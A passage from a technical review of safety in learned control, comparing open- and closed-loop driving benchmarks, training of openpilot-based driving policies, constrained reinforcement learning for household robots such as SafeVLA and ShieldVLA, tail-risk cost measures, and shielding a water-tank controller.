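The objective sets no limit on collisions, so a policy that collides more can still score as well if it imitates better. How much better it must imitate depends on λ, which Lu and colleagues had to choose by trial. They suggested making safety an explicit constraint in future work, as methods with a cost budget do.

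### Open-loop and closed-loop driving benchmarks

Lu and colleagues gave their policy the positions of surrounding vehicles. Many newer policies drive from camera images, which makes closed-loop testing harder because a simulator must generate the view from wherever the car goes. Researchers have therefore relied heavily on NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded scenes. The policy receives recorded images and plans the next four seconds. NAVSIM then simulates the plan and scores it on collisions, staying on the road, progress, comfort and time to collision.

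These are outcomes, but the policy never receives an image that results from its own plan. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore classifies the original NAVSIM as an open-loop test. A later version of NAVSIM adds a second plan from a nearby viewpoint.

AlpaSim, a simulator from the chip company NVIDIA, closes the loop. It builds three-dimensional reconstructions of real scenes and renders new images as the car moves. A run scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays at least 4 metres from its route corridor. Otherwise the score is

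min(p/0.8, 1),

where p is the distance covered as a fraction of the recorded drive.

In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared policies on both benchmarks and on HUGSIM, another closed-loop simulator. Their own policy, also called Lao Siji, came third in NVIDIA's 2026 AlpaSim challenge.

| Policy | NAVSIM, out of 100 | AlpaSim, out of 1 | HUGSIM, out of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 0.349 | 0.322 |
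| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.331 | 0.461 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 0.185 | 0.280 |
| py123d_garage | 88.6 | 0.774 | 0.457 |
| Lao Siji | 88.5 | 0.907 | 0.460 |
| openpilot, as shipped | 82.0 | 0.377 | 0.182 |

DrivoR has the best NAVSIM score but only about 40% of Lao Siji's score on AlpaSim. Part of this gap is because only Lao Siji and py123d_garage had trained in AlpaSim. On HUGSIM, where Lao Siji did not train, it no longer leads WA-JEPA, but both still score much higher than DrivoR.

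Yang and colleagues collected results that are consistent with this. They list three policies with scores on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with simulated traffic that reacts to the car. AutoVLA had the lowest NAVSIM score of the three, 89.1, and succeeded in 58% of its Bench2Drive tests. EvaDrive scored 94.9 on NAVSIM but succeeded in 40% of its Bench2Drive tests.

### How Lao Siji learns from its own driving

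Lao Siji starts from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead. The shipped model has no route input and cannot turn at junctions. Gao and colleagues left its vision network unchanged and trained about 5% of the parameters, including those of a small added network that takes in the route and the car's motion.

Training began offline on human recordings. The policy then drove through reconstructed scenes in five rounds of DAgger, each of which trained a new policy from the shipped weights. The program kept only the states that the policy reached before its first serious error in each scene. The policy learned what to do in those states from two sources of supervision.

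The first is a *map teacher*, a program with access to the exact road layout. It takes the centre line of the route, shifts it by up to half a metre to match where the human drove within the lane, and computes a smooth path back to that line. The path takes the shortest of 2, 2.5 or 3 seconds that keeps sideways acceleration within 4 metres per second squared. The teacher gives no target if the car is more than 5 metres or 60 degrees off, or if the path would pass an obstacle more closely than the human did.

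The second is a *clearance loss*. For each position in the plan, let d be the gap in metres between the car's outline and the nearest road edge or vehicle in its path. The loss is

max(0, 0.3 − d).

A policy could reduce this loss by planning to stop before it gets near anything. Gao and colleagues prevent this by splitting the correction to each planned position into a part along the path and a part across it, and discarding the part along the path. Training can then move a planned path sideways, away from an obstacle, but cannot shorten it. But this also means the policy cannot learn to brake from this loss, even where braking is the only safe response, for example when a lorry blocks the whole road.

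The map teacher doesn't teach braking either. Its targets keep the policy's planned speed or raise it if the car is lagging without a reason. Speed control instead comes from a layer of fixed rules between the policy and the car, which aims for

v* = min(v_set, v_curve, v_lead).

The first limit, v_set, is based on the car's current speed and the speed in the plan. The second, v_curve = √(a/κ), keeps sideways acceleration below a on a bend of curvature κ. For example, if a is 2 m/s² and the bend has a radius of 20 m, the limit is 6.3 m/s. The third, v_lead, comes from applying openpilot's rule for following other vehicles to the network's estimate of the vehicle ahead.

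### Steering improved and braking did not

Gao and colleagues tested each version on 433 AlpaSim scenes. All versions in the table used the speed rules, apart from the change in the last row.

| Version | Scenes scoring zero | Left the road or route | At-fault front collision | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipped openpilot | 247 | 132 | 38 | 0.38 |
| After offline training | 91 | 56 | 15 | 0.77 |
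| Lao Siji | 35 | 16 | 15 | 0.91 |
| Lao Siji without the lead-vehicle limit | 103 | 19 | 76 | 0.76 |

Offline imitation reduced failures the most, partly because it taught the policy to follow a route at all. The closed-loop rounds then reduced steering failures from 56 to 16, but front collisions stayed at 15. Removing the lead-vehicle limit raised front collisions to 76, so protection against hitting the vehicle ahead depends mainly on a hand-written rule. The policy also gathered its training data with the speed rules in place, so removing a rule makes it drive at speeds it was not trained on.

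The map teacher contributed much more to the final policy than the clearance loss, which penalises near misses. Removing the teacher's samples from the last training run lowered the mean score by 0.117. Switching off the clearance loss on the samples without a teacher target changed the score by only 0.007, too little to distinguish from chance. In a policy trained without the teacher, however, those samples raised the score by 0.111, and most of that gain disappeared without the clearance loss. The clearance loss can therefore partly replace a teacher, but it adds little when the policy already has one.

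More imitation did not improve the score. One variant trained for longer on the human recordings and had the lowest displacement error (the distance between planned and recorded positions) among comparable versions. But of the four variants whose scores did not change measurably, it had the largest increase in at-fault failures, which occurred in 18 more scenes than with its control. The exact number is uncertain because this was a development experiment, and most of those used a single training run. Directly imitating the human recordings of the training scenes lowered the score by 0.071. Gao and colleagues explain that once the policy has left the human's path, the recording describes a different position and moment in the traffic.

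Run-time changes can also help a policy without further training. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) optimised each plan for progress and distance from other vehicles, then rejected plans that came too close to where those vehicles were likely to go. On 220 Bench2Drive routes, collisions fell from 117 to 97 and average route completion rose from 56% to 72%. The check relies on the planner's own predictions of traffic, so a wrong prediction can let a dangerous plan through.

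### Errors of a few degrees at junctions

*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) looked more closely at why good open-loop plans fail, using 269 ordinary turns from AlpaSim, HUGSIM and a third closed-loop benchmark, Odyssey. Four leading models' plans succeeded on 86% to 95% of NAVSIM's turns. When the same models drove turns in closed loop, they passed between 9% and 68%, depending on the model and benchmark, even though the rule for passing was more lenient.

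Most failures did not involve other traffic. The car approached the junction normally, developed a small heading error while crossing it and did not correct the error enough. To test this, the researchers rotated the car by 4 degrees at the entrance to turns that a model otherwise passed. Rotating it in the direction each model was sensitive to caused failures in 3 of 17 turns for py123d_garage, 5 of 27 for the researchers' own policy and 14 of 44 for WA-JEPA. Shifting the car sideways by 5 centimetres caused one failure in 176 runs.

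They also rotated the plans from 71 failed turns by the car's current heading error, typically less than 2 degrees. This rescued 36 of the turns, while rotations of the same size in a random direction rescued 3. A plan can therefore take the car off the road even when it is within a couple of degrees of one that works.

Their policy is also an openpilot model, with the same kind of offline and closed-loop training as Lao Siji. On AlpaSim it passed 19% of turns as shipped, 51% after the offline stage and 76% after the closed-loop stage. Removing the speed rules lowered its overall score but did not measurably change how many turns it passed. Removing the samples from its own driving lowered its results by 9 to 15 percentage points on each of the three benchmarks.

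Deliberate disturbances helped less in the work of Gao and colleagues than in the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, who added noise to an expert's actions. Gao and colleagues pushed the car off its line at junctions and trained the policy further on data of the car returning to it. The policy then handled 23 of 27 such pushes, compared with 14 for a control that trained equally long without the new data. But it passed no more ordinary turns than the control on any benchmark, and on HUGSIM its pass rate was 17 percentage points lower.

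The policy had learned to correct itself by relying on the route input, which was accurate in training. Odyssey supplies a coarser route that can lie metres outside the lane at corners. With that route, the policy managed 2 of 12 Odyssey turns that it had driven cleanly before the extra training. It managed 11 of the 12 when given an accurate route.

### Stalled cars and other flaws in outcome scores

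A stationary car rarely hits anything, so a score that counts only collisions can favour a policy that hardly drives. On HUGSIM, the shipped openpilot had the best no-collision score of the seven models in the *Lao Siji* comparison, 0.819, but completed only 22% of its routes on average. Lao Siji scored 0.771 and completed 54%. Judged on collisions alone, the training that taught the car to follow its route would appear to have made the policy worse.

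In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether policies could cope with a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. One policy, LAW, had no pedestrian collisions in 163 simulated encounters, but it never got past the pedestrian's crossing point and covered only 4% of the distance that a rule-based expert drove.

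To detect such behaviour, Luo and colleagues paired every encounter with a control that had the same street and parked vehicle but no pedestrian. The controls also matter in training. When they trained another policy, ReCogDrive, without the controls, the share of its plans that avoided the pedestrian during the critical seconds rose from 75% to 94%. However, the policy had learned to brake whether or not a pedestrian was there, and on streets without one its plans covered only 22% of the expert's distance instead of 67%.

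Adding progress to the score removes the reward for stalling but creates other problems. In AlpaSim, a policy that safely covers 40% of the distance in every scene gets the same average score, 0.5, as one that completes half of the scenes perfectly and crashes in the other half. Yang and colleagues warn that a policy can raise a combined score like this through the score's easiest component without driving better overall, and they recommend reporting the components separately.

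The AlpaSim score also ignores traffic lights, and the replayed traffic doesn't react. A vehicle repeating its recorded path can rear-end a car that stops correctly at a red light but sets off a little late. Gao and colleagues tried making Lao Siji stop in exactly the same place and for the same time as the human, and saw no measurable gain. In 31 of the 35 front collisions where they knew the human's timing, Lao Siji was ahead of the human, typically by two seconds. They suspect the parts of their method that keep the car from driving too slowly contributed to this, but did not test it.

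### A van and a hidden pedestrian

Luo and colleagues also tried their training on a full-size vehicle, where the version trained on its own driving did worse than the version trained only on the expert's. They used ReCogDrive, which plans eight positions, or waypoints, half a second apart.

In the first, open-loop stage, a rule-based expert drove past the parked vehicle in reconstructed streets. The expert slowed to 4 metres per second before reaching the vehicle and braked harder if a pedestrian appeared. ReCogDrive learned to match the expert's next four seconds of driving, using images along the expert's own path. The "flywheel" of the title refers to what happened after each of five rounds, when Luo and colleagues checked which encounters still led to collisions and generated more examples of those.

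The second, closed-loop stage started from the result of the first and again followed DAgger, with the expert supplying a plan from each state that ReCogDrive reached near the parked vehicle. Both stages used outcomes to choose a checkpoint, but neither used a reward. In the open-loop stage, Luo and colleagues kept the version whose plans most often avoided the pedestrian. In the closed-loop stage, they favoured the version with the fewest pedestrian collisions in simulated runs. For both choices, they also set limits on overcautious driving and on error in ordinary traffic.

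They then tested three versions on a Ford E-Transit van in an empty car park. A rope pulled a child-sized dummy out from behind a parked vehicle. A run counted as a safe passage if the safety driver did not have to brake to prevent a collision. For the last column of the table, the expert drove the van and the researchers checked what each version would have planned from the same camera images.

| Version of ReCogDrive | Safe passages in simulation | Safe passages in the van | Van's median speed when the dummy appeared | Plans that avoided the dummy |
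|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 15% | 1 of 5 | 4.0 m/s | 78% |
| After open-loop training | 43% | 4 of 5 | 2.9 m/s | 99% |
| After closed-loop training | 86% | 2 of 5 | 4.4 m/s | 65% |

The closed-loop stage doubled the rate of safe passages in simulation but halved it in the van. Luo and colleagues suggest that this is because the simulator carried out only the first waypoint of each plan before the policy produced a new one. A policy can do well in that setup if its first waypoint is good, even when the rest of the plan is poor. The share of whole plans that avoided the pedestrian also fell in simulation, from 77% to 53%, after the closed-loop stage.

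The van's computer took about 0.8 seconds to produce a plan. The first waypoint was set for half a second ahead, so its time had already passed, and the van probably depended on the later waypoints that the simulator never used. This supports the explanation, but Luo and colleagues did not test it by retraining with a simulator that follows more of each plan. The expert's targets in the closed-loop stage still covered the whole plan, so any emphasis on the first waypoint would have to come from the states the policy visited or from the choice of checkpoint.

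Each version also had only five runs. If the two trained versions were equally safe, and six of their ten runs succeeded, the open-loop version would do at least this much better by chance about one time in four. The speeds are more informative than the counts. After open-loop training, the van slowed down before the dummy was visible, which left 3.6 seconds before the crossing point instead of 1.9. None of the three versions brought the van to a complete stop.

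The other policies' simulated results give less reason to prefer open-loop training. The open-loop stage raised the share of AutoVLA's plans that avoided the pedestrian from 26% to 58%, but pedestrian collisions in closed loop also rose, from 36% of encounters to 75%. The closed-loop stage then reduced them to 12%. Luo and colleagues did not let AutoVLA control the van, so it is unknown whether that improvement would have carried over from simulation.

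### Learning from drivers' takeovers

Another kind of outcome comes from cars already on the road, where a human driver takes over when the policy seems to be getting into trouble. For *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected 11,162 recordings of takeovers from production vehicles in three Chinese cities. If a driver intervenes late, a policy that imitates the recording directly would learn to react late as well. Drivers also sometimes take over when the policy's plan was reasonable.

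Ren and colleagues therefore trained a separate network, the *scorer*, to rate possible trajectories for each scene. The candidates included the deployed policy's own plans, randomly altered copies of them, and the driver's correction moved forward by 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. In normal driving, the scorer learned to prefer the candidate closest to what the car had done. For the six seconds before a takeover, a further loss lowered the rating of the recorded trajectory relative to the alternatives.

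The comparison covered several ways of using this information, each starting from the same policy and using the same data and amount of training. The test used 587 difficult scenes in a closed-loop simulator with replayed traffic.

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None beyond the deployed policy | 70.9% |
| Imitation of the takeover recordings | 75.3% |
| Direct optimisation of the scorer's rating | 77.3% |
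| Imitation of trajectories chosen by the scorer | 81.6% |

Using the scorer's rating as a reward produced a policy that succeeded in only 12 more scenes than plain imitation, a difference that may be due to chance. Using the scorer to correct the imitation targets led to success in 37 more scenes than plain imitation. Ren and colleagues suggest that optimising the rating directly moves the policy towards plans unlike those the scorer was trained on, where its ratings are less reliable. When the scorer only selects targets, its candidates stay close to the deployed policy's plans and the driver's recorded movements.

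The best method also left most of the recordings unchanged. It replaced a target only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if a candidate scored clearly higher, which happened for about a third of the samples in that period. Dropping both conditions raised the share of samples with replaced targets to 78% and lowered the success rate by two percentage points. Ren and colleagues list success checks for valid output and for collisions with road users, obstacles and kerbs, but none for progress, so some of the improvement could have come from more cautious driving.

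## Constrained reinforcement learning for robots that follow instructions

*Constrained reinforcement learning* makes safety an explicit constraint, as Lu and colleagues suggested for driving policies. The designer limits the expected harm per run, and the training program works out how large a penalty keeps the policy within that limit. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a simulated household robot this way. The robot had 84% fewer safety violations than one trained on task reward alone, but it still averaged eight violations per run on the hardest task.

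### A price for violations

The formal setting is a *constrained Markov decision process*. At each step, the policy takes an action a in state s, and the plant moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The step earns a reward r(s, a) and incurs a safety cost c(s, a), which is never negative. Let J_R(θ) be the expected total reward of a run when the policy has parameters θ, and J_C(θ) the expected total cost. The problem is to

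maximise J_R(θ) subject to J_C(θ) ≤ d,

where d is the budget. Most versions give later steps slightly less weight, and some have several costs with a budget for each.

The usual method replaces the constraint with a price λ, called the *Lagrange multiplier*:

L(θ, λ) = J_R(θ) − λ(J_C(θ) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The policy that earns the most reward within the budget is the one that maximises L when, for each policy, λ ≥ 0 is chosen to make L as small as possible. If a policy is over budget, the bracket is positive, so raising λ lowers L without limit. If it is within budget, L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals J_R.

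Training approximates this contest by updating the price and the policy in turn. The price follows the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − d)),

where α is a step size. For the task of finding an object, SafeVLA started with λ = 0.001, α = 0.035 and a budget of 2.32 violations per run. If runs average 12.32 violations, the first update raises λ to 0.001 + 0.035 × 10 = 0.351.

The policy update then compares each action with the policy's usual behaviour in the same state. Suppose that cutting through a narrow gap brings 1 more unit of reward than usual and 2 more violations. Its net advantage is 1 − 2λ. At the starting value of λ, 0.001, this is 0.998, so training makes the shortcut more likely. At λ = 0.351 the advantage falls to 0.298. If the average number of violations has not changed by the next round, λ reaches 0.701 and the advantage becomes −0.402, so training makes the shortcut less likely.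 When the average falls below the limit, λ decreases.

The Lagrange multiplier responds late because it is a running sum of the amounts by which past violations exceeded the limit. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) identifies this as the integral part of a PID controller, with the training process as the plant. Integral control alone overshoots and oscillates, which causes violations during training, so the paper adds the proportional and derivative parts. Zhang and colleagues also tested this version. Average violations fell from 1.85 to 1.64 when the robot had to find an object but rose from 0.37 to 2.27 when it had to pick one up.

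These methods limit only the average cost, so rare disasters can fit within the budget, as in the opening section. With a budget of 1 per run, a robot that spills boiling water on someone in 1% of its runs, at a cost of 100 per spill, has the same average cost as one that scuffs a wall on every run, at a cost of 1, and both exactly meet the budget. Training can also miss the spills, since a batch of 32 runs has a 72% chance of containing none. The measured cost of such a batch is zero, so training lowers the penalty weight on violations.

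### SafeVLA's tasks and costs

SafeVLA controls a wheeled robot with one arm and two cameras. It receives a written instruction to find an object in a house of several rooms, pick up an object in front of it, or fetch an object, which combines finding and picking up. At each step it chooses one of 20 actions, such as moving 20 centimetres or extending the arm, and a run lasts at most 600 steps. Zhang and colleagues used 150,000 computer-generated houses and tested SafeVLA in houses not used in training.

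The simulator adds 1 to the cost for each of five kinds of violation:

- **Corner:** the robot collides with something in a confined space.
- **Blind spot:** it hits an object that it saw earlier but that is now out of view.
- **Fragile collection:** it disturbs items in a dense cluster.
- **Critical point:** it makes a precariously placed object move or fall. The program finds such objects by giving everything a tiny push and checking what moves.
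- **Dangerous equipment:** it touches something on a list of hazards, such as a gas appliance.

Touching a gas appliance therefore has the same cost as bumping a door frame. Zhang and colleagues chose equal costs for simplicity, because severity depends on context. Read literally, the definitions also assign no cost to hitting a visible sofa in an open room. Such gaps may be rare in practice. GPT-4 proposed five further categories, including hitting walls and getting stuck in doorways, but the original five already covered 95% to 100% of the incidents.

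Training started from SPOC, a vision-language-action model that had learned by imitation, and continued for 15 to 25 million steps of constrained reinforcement learning. The table compares the resulting policy with SPOC and with two other policies trained from SPOC. FLaRe learned from task reward alone, and FLaRe-RS learned from task reward minus a fixed penalty for each violation.

| Method | Find: success | Find: violations | Pick up: success | Pick up: violations | Fetch: success | Fetch: violations |
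|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC (imitation) | 43.0% | 13.5 | 86.0% | 10.3 | 14.0% | 14.0 |
| FLaRe | 82.2% | 12.4 | 91.2% | 7.1 | 60.5% | 43.4 |
| FLaRe-RS | 75.0% | 4.8 | 91.8% | 7.5 | 45.0% | 18.2 |
| SafeVLA | 86.5% | 1.9 | 92.8% | 0.4 | 63.7% | 8.1 |

The 84% reduction is relative to FLaRe, summed over the three tasks. Relative to supervised imitation, the reduction is 73%, ranging from 42% on fetching to 96% on picking up. SafeVLA also succeeded more often than imitation on every task. Most of the extra success came from the task reward, since FLaRe had nearly as much, but the reward alone also tripled the violations on fetching. Imitation was still unsafe when the model had better information about the target. A larger SPOC model given the target's exact outline in the image found objects 85% of the time but averaged 17.5 violations.

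*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026), which uses SafeVLA's trained models, warns that a low safety cost can also mean that a run ended early. Early endings are unlikely to explain these results, because success rose as violations fell.

The eight violations per fetch are within the budget of about 8.7 per run. Zhang and colleagues set each task's budget at 20% of FLaRe's cost, so fetching, where the unconstrained robot committed the most violations, also had the largest budget. They also tried budgets of 10% and 50% for finding objects. The measured cost rose and fell with the budget, and success dropped slightly at 10%.

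The policy also needs to encounter hazards during training. When Zhang and colleagues trained it in one-room scenes without the hazardous arrangements, violations in the object-finding task rose from 1.9 to 5.0, although the constraint was the same.

### When the task or the scene changes

Some of the best evidence for SafeVLA comes from tasks with unfamiliar goals and instructions that made success almost impossible. On these tasks, FLaRe averaged 72 violations per run, SPOC 15 and SafeVLA 2. SafeVLA typically explored for a while and then stopped moving much, whereas the others kept colliding with things. When the instruction used a synonym for the object, FLaRe's violations rose from 12 to 41, while SafeVLA's rose from 1.9 to 2.5.

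SafeVLA exceeded its training budgets on both tasks in new conditions, though. With different colours on the walls, floors and doors, it averaged 3.1 violations when finding objects and 15.3 when fetching them. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version on a real two-armed robot and describe its obstacle avoidance as consistent with the simulation, but give no violation rates for it.

They report that constrained training eliminated runs with more than 10 violations and reduced the worst case to a thirty-fifth of FLaRe's. The first claim can hardly be true of fetching, where the average was eight violations per run. Tests of this size can also easily miss rare accidents, since an accident that happens once in 1,000 runs has an 82% chance of not appearing in 200.

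### ShieldVLA: reward in safe states, recovery near danger

SafeVLA penalises a violation equally in every state. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, argue that this makes a policy too cautious in safe states and still leaves violations in dangerous ones. Their method first estimates whether failure is avoidable, then trains the policy differently depending on the estimate.

The estimate starts from a safety margin ℓ(s), which is positive in safe states and negative during a violation. The value of a state is the worst margin that the robot will encounter if it acts as safely as possible from there:

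V(s) = max over policies of [min over future times t of ℓ(s_t)].

Suppose the safest available policy leads to margins of 3, 1, −1 and 2. Their sum is positive, but V is −1, so a violation is already unavoidable even though the current margin is 3. The states with V ≥ 0 form the maximal safe set from the opening section.

A network called the *safety critic* learns to estimate this value, Q(s, a), for each action. After each step, training moves the estimate towards

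(1 − γ)ℓ(s) + γ min{ℓ(s), Q(s′, a′)},

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ is slightly below 1. The target is close to the lower of the current margin and the estimate for the next step. A violation therefore lowers the estimate for the step before it, then for the one before that, until the critic can flag danger well in advance.

If the critic's estimate for the policy's action is above a small threshold, training uses only the task reward. Otherwise, it ignores the reward and changes the action to raise the estimate. The strength of this recovery update follows the same rule as SafeVLA's Lagrange multiplier, so training still has an average-cost budget, but that budget affects only the states that the critic flags.

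Despite its name, ShieldVLA is a training method. The finished policy runs alone, and nothing blocks a dangerous action.

| Simulated task | SafeVLA: success | ShieldVLA: success | SafeVLA: cost | ShieldVLA: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a car seen from above | 22% | 32% | 2.66 | 1.30 |
| Driving a small wheeled robot | 34% | 54% | 14.6 | 6.90 |
| Household robot, finding | 59% | 68% | 1.82 | 1.44 |
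| Household robot, fetching | 34% | 49% | 8.98 | 5.50 |
| Moving an arm past a cylinder | 34% | 45% | 13.4 | 3.50 |

Tayal and Nambi report that ShieldVLA's cumulative safety cost was on average 57% lower than SafeVLA's and its success rate was 0.13 higher. The values in the table give the same difference in success rate, but a smaller reduction in cost: 47% when averaged across the five tasks, or 55% if the costs are added up first.

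A run counts as a success here only if the robot reaches the goal without breaking any safety rule. This is why SafeVLA scores 59% on finding objects, compared with 86.5% in its own evaluation. If the two tests are comparable, about a quarter of its runs completed the task but broke a safety rule, which cannot be inferred from the average cost of 1.8.

Tayal and Nambi trained ShieldVLA with three random seeds per task, and the spread between seeds was small compared with ShieldVLA's lead, but they give only one figure per task for SafeVLA. ShieldVLA's cost exceeded its training budget on two tasks, at 6.9 against 3 for the wheeled robot and 3.5 against 2 for the arm. The wheeled robot's test runs could last four times as long as its training runs, which may explain why it went over budget.

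In one experiment on the wheeled robot, Tayal and Nambi kept the critic but replaced the switch between reward and recovery with an ordinary penalty, which used the critic's estimates and a multiplier. The cost was 7.8, close to ShieldVLA's 6.9 and far below SafeVLA's 14.6, but success was only 33%. On this task, the critic seems to account for most of the safety gain and the switch for the gain in success.

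### Where the cost signal comes from

SafeVLA's costs require a simulator that tracks where every object is. ShieldVLA instead gets its margins from Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model, which rates each camera image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is heading towards it. A weighted sum of the ratings gives a danger score. To convert the score into a margin, Tayal and Nambi fit a curve using one label per run, which records whether anything unsafe happened.

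For single images, the danger score is barely better than guessing. A standard measure is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe image scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Qwen3-VL scored 0.548 on the household robot. This somewhat understates its performance, because every image from an unsafe run counted as unsafe, including those from long before the incident. On the wheeled robot, where the true distances were known, it scored 0.608 for images before contact, even after a larger model had suggested two additional questions.

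Replacing the score with a plain collision signal gave mixed results. Cost and success both fell on the wheeled robot (where cost went from 6.9 to 2.8) and the arm. On the fetching task, success rose from 49% to 60% and cost rose from 5.5 to 7.1. The best support for the score comes from the car, where a critic trained on exact distances did only slightly better, with 38% success instead of 32% and a cost of 1.13 instead of 1.30.

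It is therefore unclear whether such scores detect approaching danger. Another research group changed its conclusion on this within a few months. In *Seeing Before Colliding*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained simulated racing and driving policies with scores from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a caption. One caption was "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". They added the average danger score to the multiplier update and concluded that the score rose before collisions, so the penalty for violations could rise early.

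Tetteh and Fleming's next paper, *Vision—Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), found no support for this. In 360 racing runs, the danger score was lower on average in the 1 to 40 steps before a collision than at other times. Its effect on the multiplier was also negligible, at most 0.00036 in any of 189 training runs. Even a perfect score could not have warned of a particular collision through the multiplier, because the update used an average over thousands of steps, which discards the timing.

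The policies sometimes became safer. In the hardest driving setting, the share of runs with more than four times the budgeted cost fell from 31.6% to 19.4%, but in the easiest it rose from 14.0% to 32.7%. Some of the improvement in the hardest setting may come from driving less, since 29% of the new policies' runs there had no cost and almost no reward, compared with 5% for the ordinary policies. In the racing task, none of 1,000 runs completed the first stage of the route, and cost mostly tracked the distance covered.

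Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, then examined what the score measures. The gap between how well the view matched "safe" captions and how well it matched "danger" captions shrank about 20 steps before contact. But the change was large when the nearest hazard was far away and too small to distinguish from zero when it was close. Negating the safe captions made almost no difference, while using captions about unrelated scenes reversed the effect. Nearly all the captions describe a racecar on a track, so the most likely explanation is that the score falls when the view stops looking like that scene, for example because the car has turned sideways.

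They also trained driving policies with a reward bonus scaled by CLIP's confidence, and compared this with a bonus scaled by a constant. The rate of very costly runs was 28.1% without the bonus, 19.2% with CLIP's confidence and 17.6% with the constant. Since the constant reduced the rate at least as much, the safer policy does not show that the confidence signal responds to danger.

ShieldVLA queries a newer model with specific questions about obstacles, so these results do not directly discredit it. The danger score did rise before contact for a larger CLIP model, and less consistently for Qwen2-VL, an earlier relative of ShieldVLA's scorer, but it is untested whether those models had detected the hazard. Training ShieldVLA's critic on scores shuffled between images would be a useful check.

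Other researchers change the cost signal. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a vision-language-action model on future safety costs that a video model predicts from the robot's actions. For robots that can measure distance, *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) uses a cost that begins before contact, so training can penalise the robot before a collision without interpreting images.

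### Rare disasters within the budget

The problem in the boiling-water example also occurs with standard constrained algorithms. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) applied the same tests to these algorithms and found policies that met the limit on average, although a small fraction of runs far exceeded it.

The simplest reply is to tighten the budget. Cutting it from 1 to 0.1 limits the spill to one run in 1,000, but also rules out a robot that scuffs a wall more than once in ten runs. If the budget is zero, the measured cost can never be below it, so the weight on cost (the Lagrange multiplier) never falls, and training may push the policy towards doing nothing.

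A tail-risk measure such as *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, targets the worst runs instead. CVaR is the average cost over a chosen worst fraction of runs, such as the worst 10%. For the robot that spills water in 1% of runs, CVaR is 10, because a tenth of those worst runs cost 100 and the rest cost nothing. For the robot that always scuffs a wall, it is 1. A CVaR limit of 1 therefore permits the scuffs but allows the spill in only one run in 1,000. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) proves that using CVaR in the multiplier update always raises the multiplier by at least as much as using the average. Zhang and colleagues list CVaR among their plans for SafeVLA.

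The difficulty is measuring the tail. The worst 10% of 32 runs is about three runs, and most batches contain no spill at all. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) instead limits the probability that a run's cost exceeds a threshold. Cantelli's inequality bounds the probability of exceeding the mean by k or more:

σ² / (σ² + k²),

where σ² is the variance of the cost. For the spilling robot, the bound on a cost of 50 or more is 4%, while the true probability is 1%. The method suits tasks in which most runs incur some cost. If every run in a batch is free of cost, the estimated variance is zero as well.

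*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) uses extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, to extrapolate from moderately bad runs to extreme ones. This should work best when mild and severe accidents have the same causes, but how often a robot scuffs walls is a poor guide to how often it will spill water. *BCPPO* (2026) keeps the limit on average cost and also penalizes actions on which several cost predictors disagree, since rare events leave some actions with little data. It does not treat the disagreement as a probability of disaster.

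A per-step constraint requires the margin to be non-negative at every step, rather than on average. ShieldVLA's critic approximates this requirement but has to learn it from experience. Tayal and Nambi acknowledge that the critic can find the boundary of the safe set only in regions the policy visits, and that their evidence for safety is empirical, without a formal guarantee.

*VLSA* (2025) argues that training like SafeVLA's leaves nothing to enforce a limit once the robot is operating. It proposes adding a separate layer to enforce limits during operation, as safety filters do by overriding dangerous actions.

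## Shielding a water tank by computing its safe actions in advance

ShieldVLA's critic had to learn from experience which states make a violation unavoidable. If the plant has a finite model, a program can compute those states before the learner acts. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses such a computation to build a *shield*, which permits only actions after which the system can still satisfy its safety rule forever. In one example, the learner controls a hot-water tank. It must find a way to use little energy without letting the tank overflow or run dry, and it isn't told how the heater's energy use depends on the water level.

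### The rule and the model

The tank holds 100 litres, and once a second the learner sets the inlet valve to open or closed. The safety rule has two parts. The level must stay above 0 and below 100 litres, and after every change the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds, to limit wear. Alshiekh and colleagues write the rule in *linear temporal logic*, a notation for statements about sequences of events. The part about closing the valve is

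G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close),

where G means "at every step" and each X means "one step later". If the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must also be closed at the two steps after that.

A program can translate the formula into a *finite automaton*, which is a list of states with rules for moving between them. Six states are enough for the valve:

| Current setting and its age | Permitted next | Next state |
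|---|---|---|
| Open, 1 second | Open | Open, 2 seconds |
| Open, 2 seconds | Open | Open, 3 or more |
| Open, 3 or more | Either | Open, 3 or more; or closed, 1 second |
| Closed, 1 second | Closed | Closed, 2 seconds |
| Closed, 2 seconds | Closed | Closed, 3 or more |
| Closed, 3 or more | Either | Closed, 3 or more; or open, 1 second |

Any other setting leads to an error state with no way out, and so does a level of 0 or 100.

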